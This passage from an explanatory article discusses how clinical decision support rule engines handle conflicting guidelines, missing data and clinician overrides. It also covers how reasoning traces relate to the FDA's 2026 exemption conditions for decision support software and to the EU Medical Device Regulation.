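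Other conflicts have no such solution. A patient with an irregular heartbeat and a recent stomach bleed may need a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, but the same drug could cause another bleed. The choice depends on how likely each event is and which one the patient fears more. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) applies a hybrid approach to such conflicts. A solver can find them, but any ranking used to resolve one involves a medical judgment, so clinicians have to approve it.

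Missing data is a problem even when the rules agree. If a rule needs ten facts and each is on record for 95% of patients, independently of the others, all ten are available for only about 60% of patients. For the rest, the engine would have to abstain or assume the missing values. A doctor can often get a missing fact by asking a question, so the system should list the missing facts in order of importance instead of just returning "undetermined".

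Doctors also depart from guidelines for good reasons. A patient near the end of life may need a dose of painkiller that a standard limit forbids, or may refuse a recommended treatment. A builder can add an exception for each common reason, but someone must then enter another fact for each exception. It is more practical to let doctors override most rules with a short explanation and to review the explanations regularly. For the painkiller alerts, such a review would probably have shown that previous use of the drug was a reason for overrides.

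### Whether a rule trace satisfies regulators

In the US, software that supports medical decisions can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may mean that the maker needs clearance before selling it. A 2016 law exempts some of this software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from 29 January, explains the four conditions that a program must meet to be exempt:

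- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information, such as a single lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the software.

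The tramadol rule would probably meet the first three conditions as an alert. The FDA's examples of acceptable functions include warnings about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, and recommendations that follow a drug's current label. On a strict reading, software that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition. But the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

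A trace covers part of the fourth condition. The FDA recommends explaining how the logic applied to the particular patient, and a trace can do this well. For example, it can show that the patient's clearance is 27, which is below the limit of 30, so the label recommends no more than 200 mg a day. But the FDA also recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the patients it suits, the data it needs, and how the developers built and tested it. Doctors should be able to see which version of a guideline the software uses, and whether any data is missing or unexpected.

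The outdated blood test shows why these additions matter. If the trace showed only a clearance of 70 and a permitted dose, a doctor could check every step without noticing that the test was out of date. The doctor needs to see the date and source beside the number. The guidance also warns against information overload, so a screen with 40 logical steps might not meet the condition even if every step is correct.

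A reasoning trace is not enough to qualify software for the exemption when a decision is urgent, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency also notes that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance still doesn't settle when a decision is "time critical". A gate that blocks an order and allows no override may also fail the third condition, because it arguably directs the doctor's judgment. The exemption does not cover recommendations to patients or caregivers.

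The law does not require an exact engine. The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer may describe, so a language model that answers directly could also qualify. But its developer would find it harder to show the real basis for a recommendation, because the model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no similar exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as guiding an individual patient's treatment. As adopted, the regulation's Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in class III if the decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above before the maker can sell it, and the AI Act may add further duties. A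 clear trace could help the maker show that the product is safe, but the assessment would still be required.
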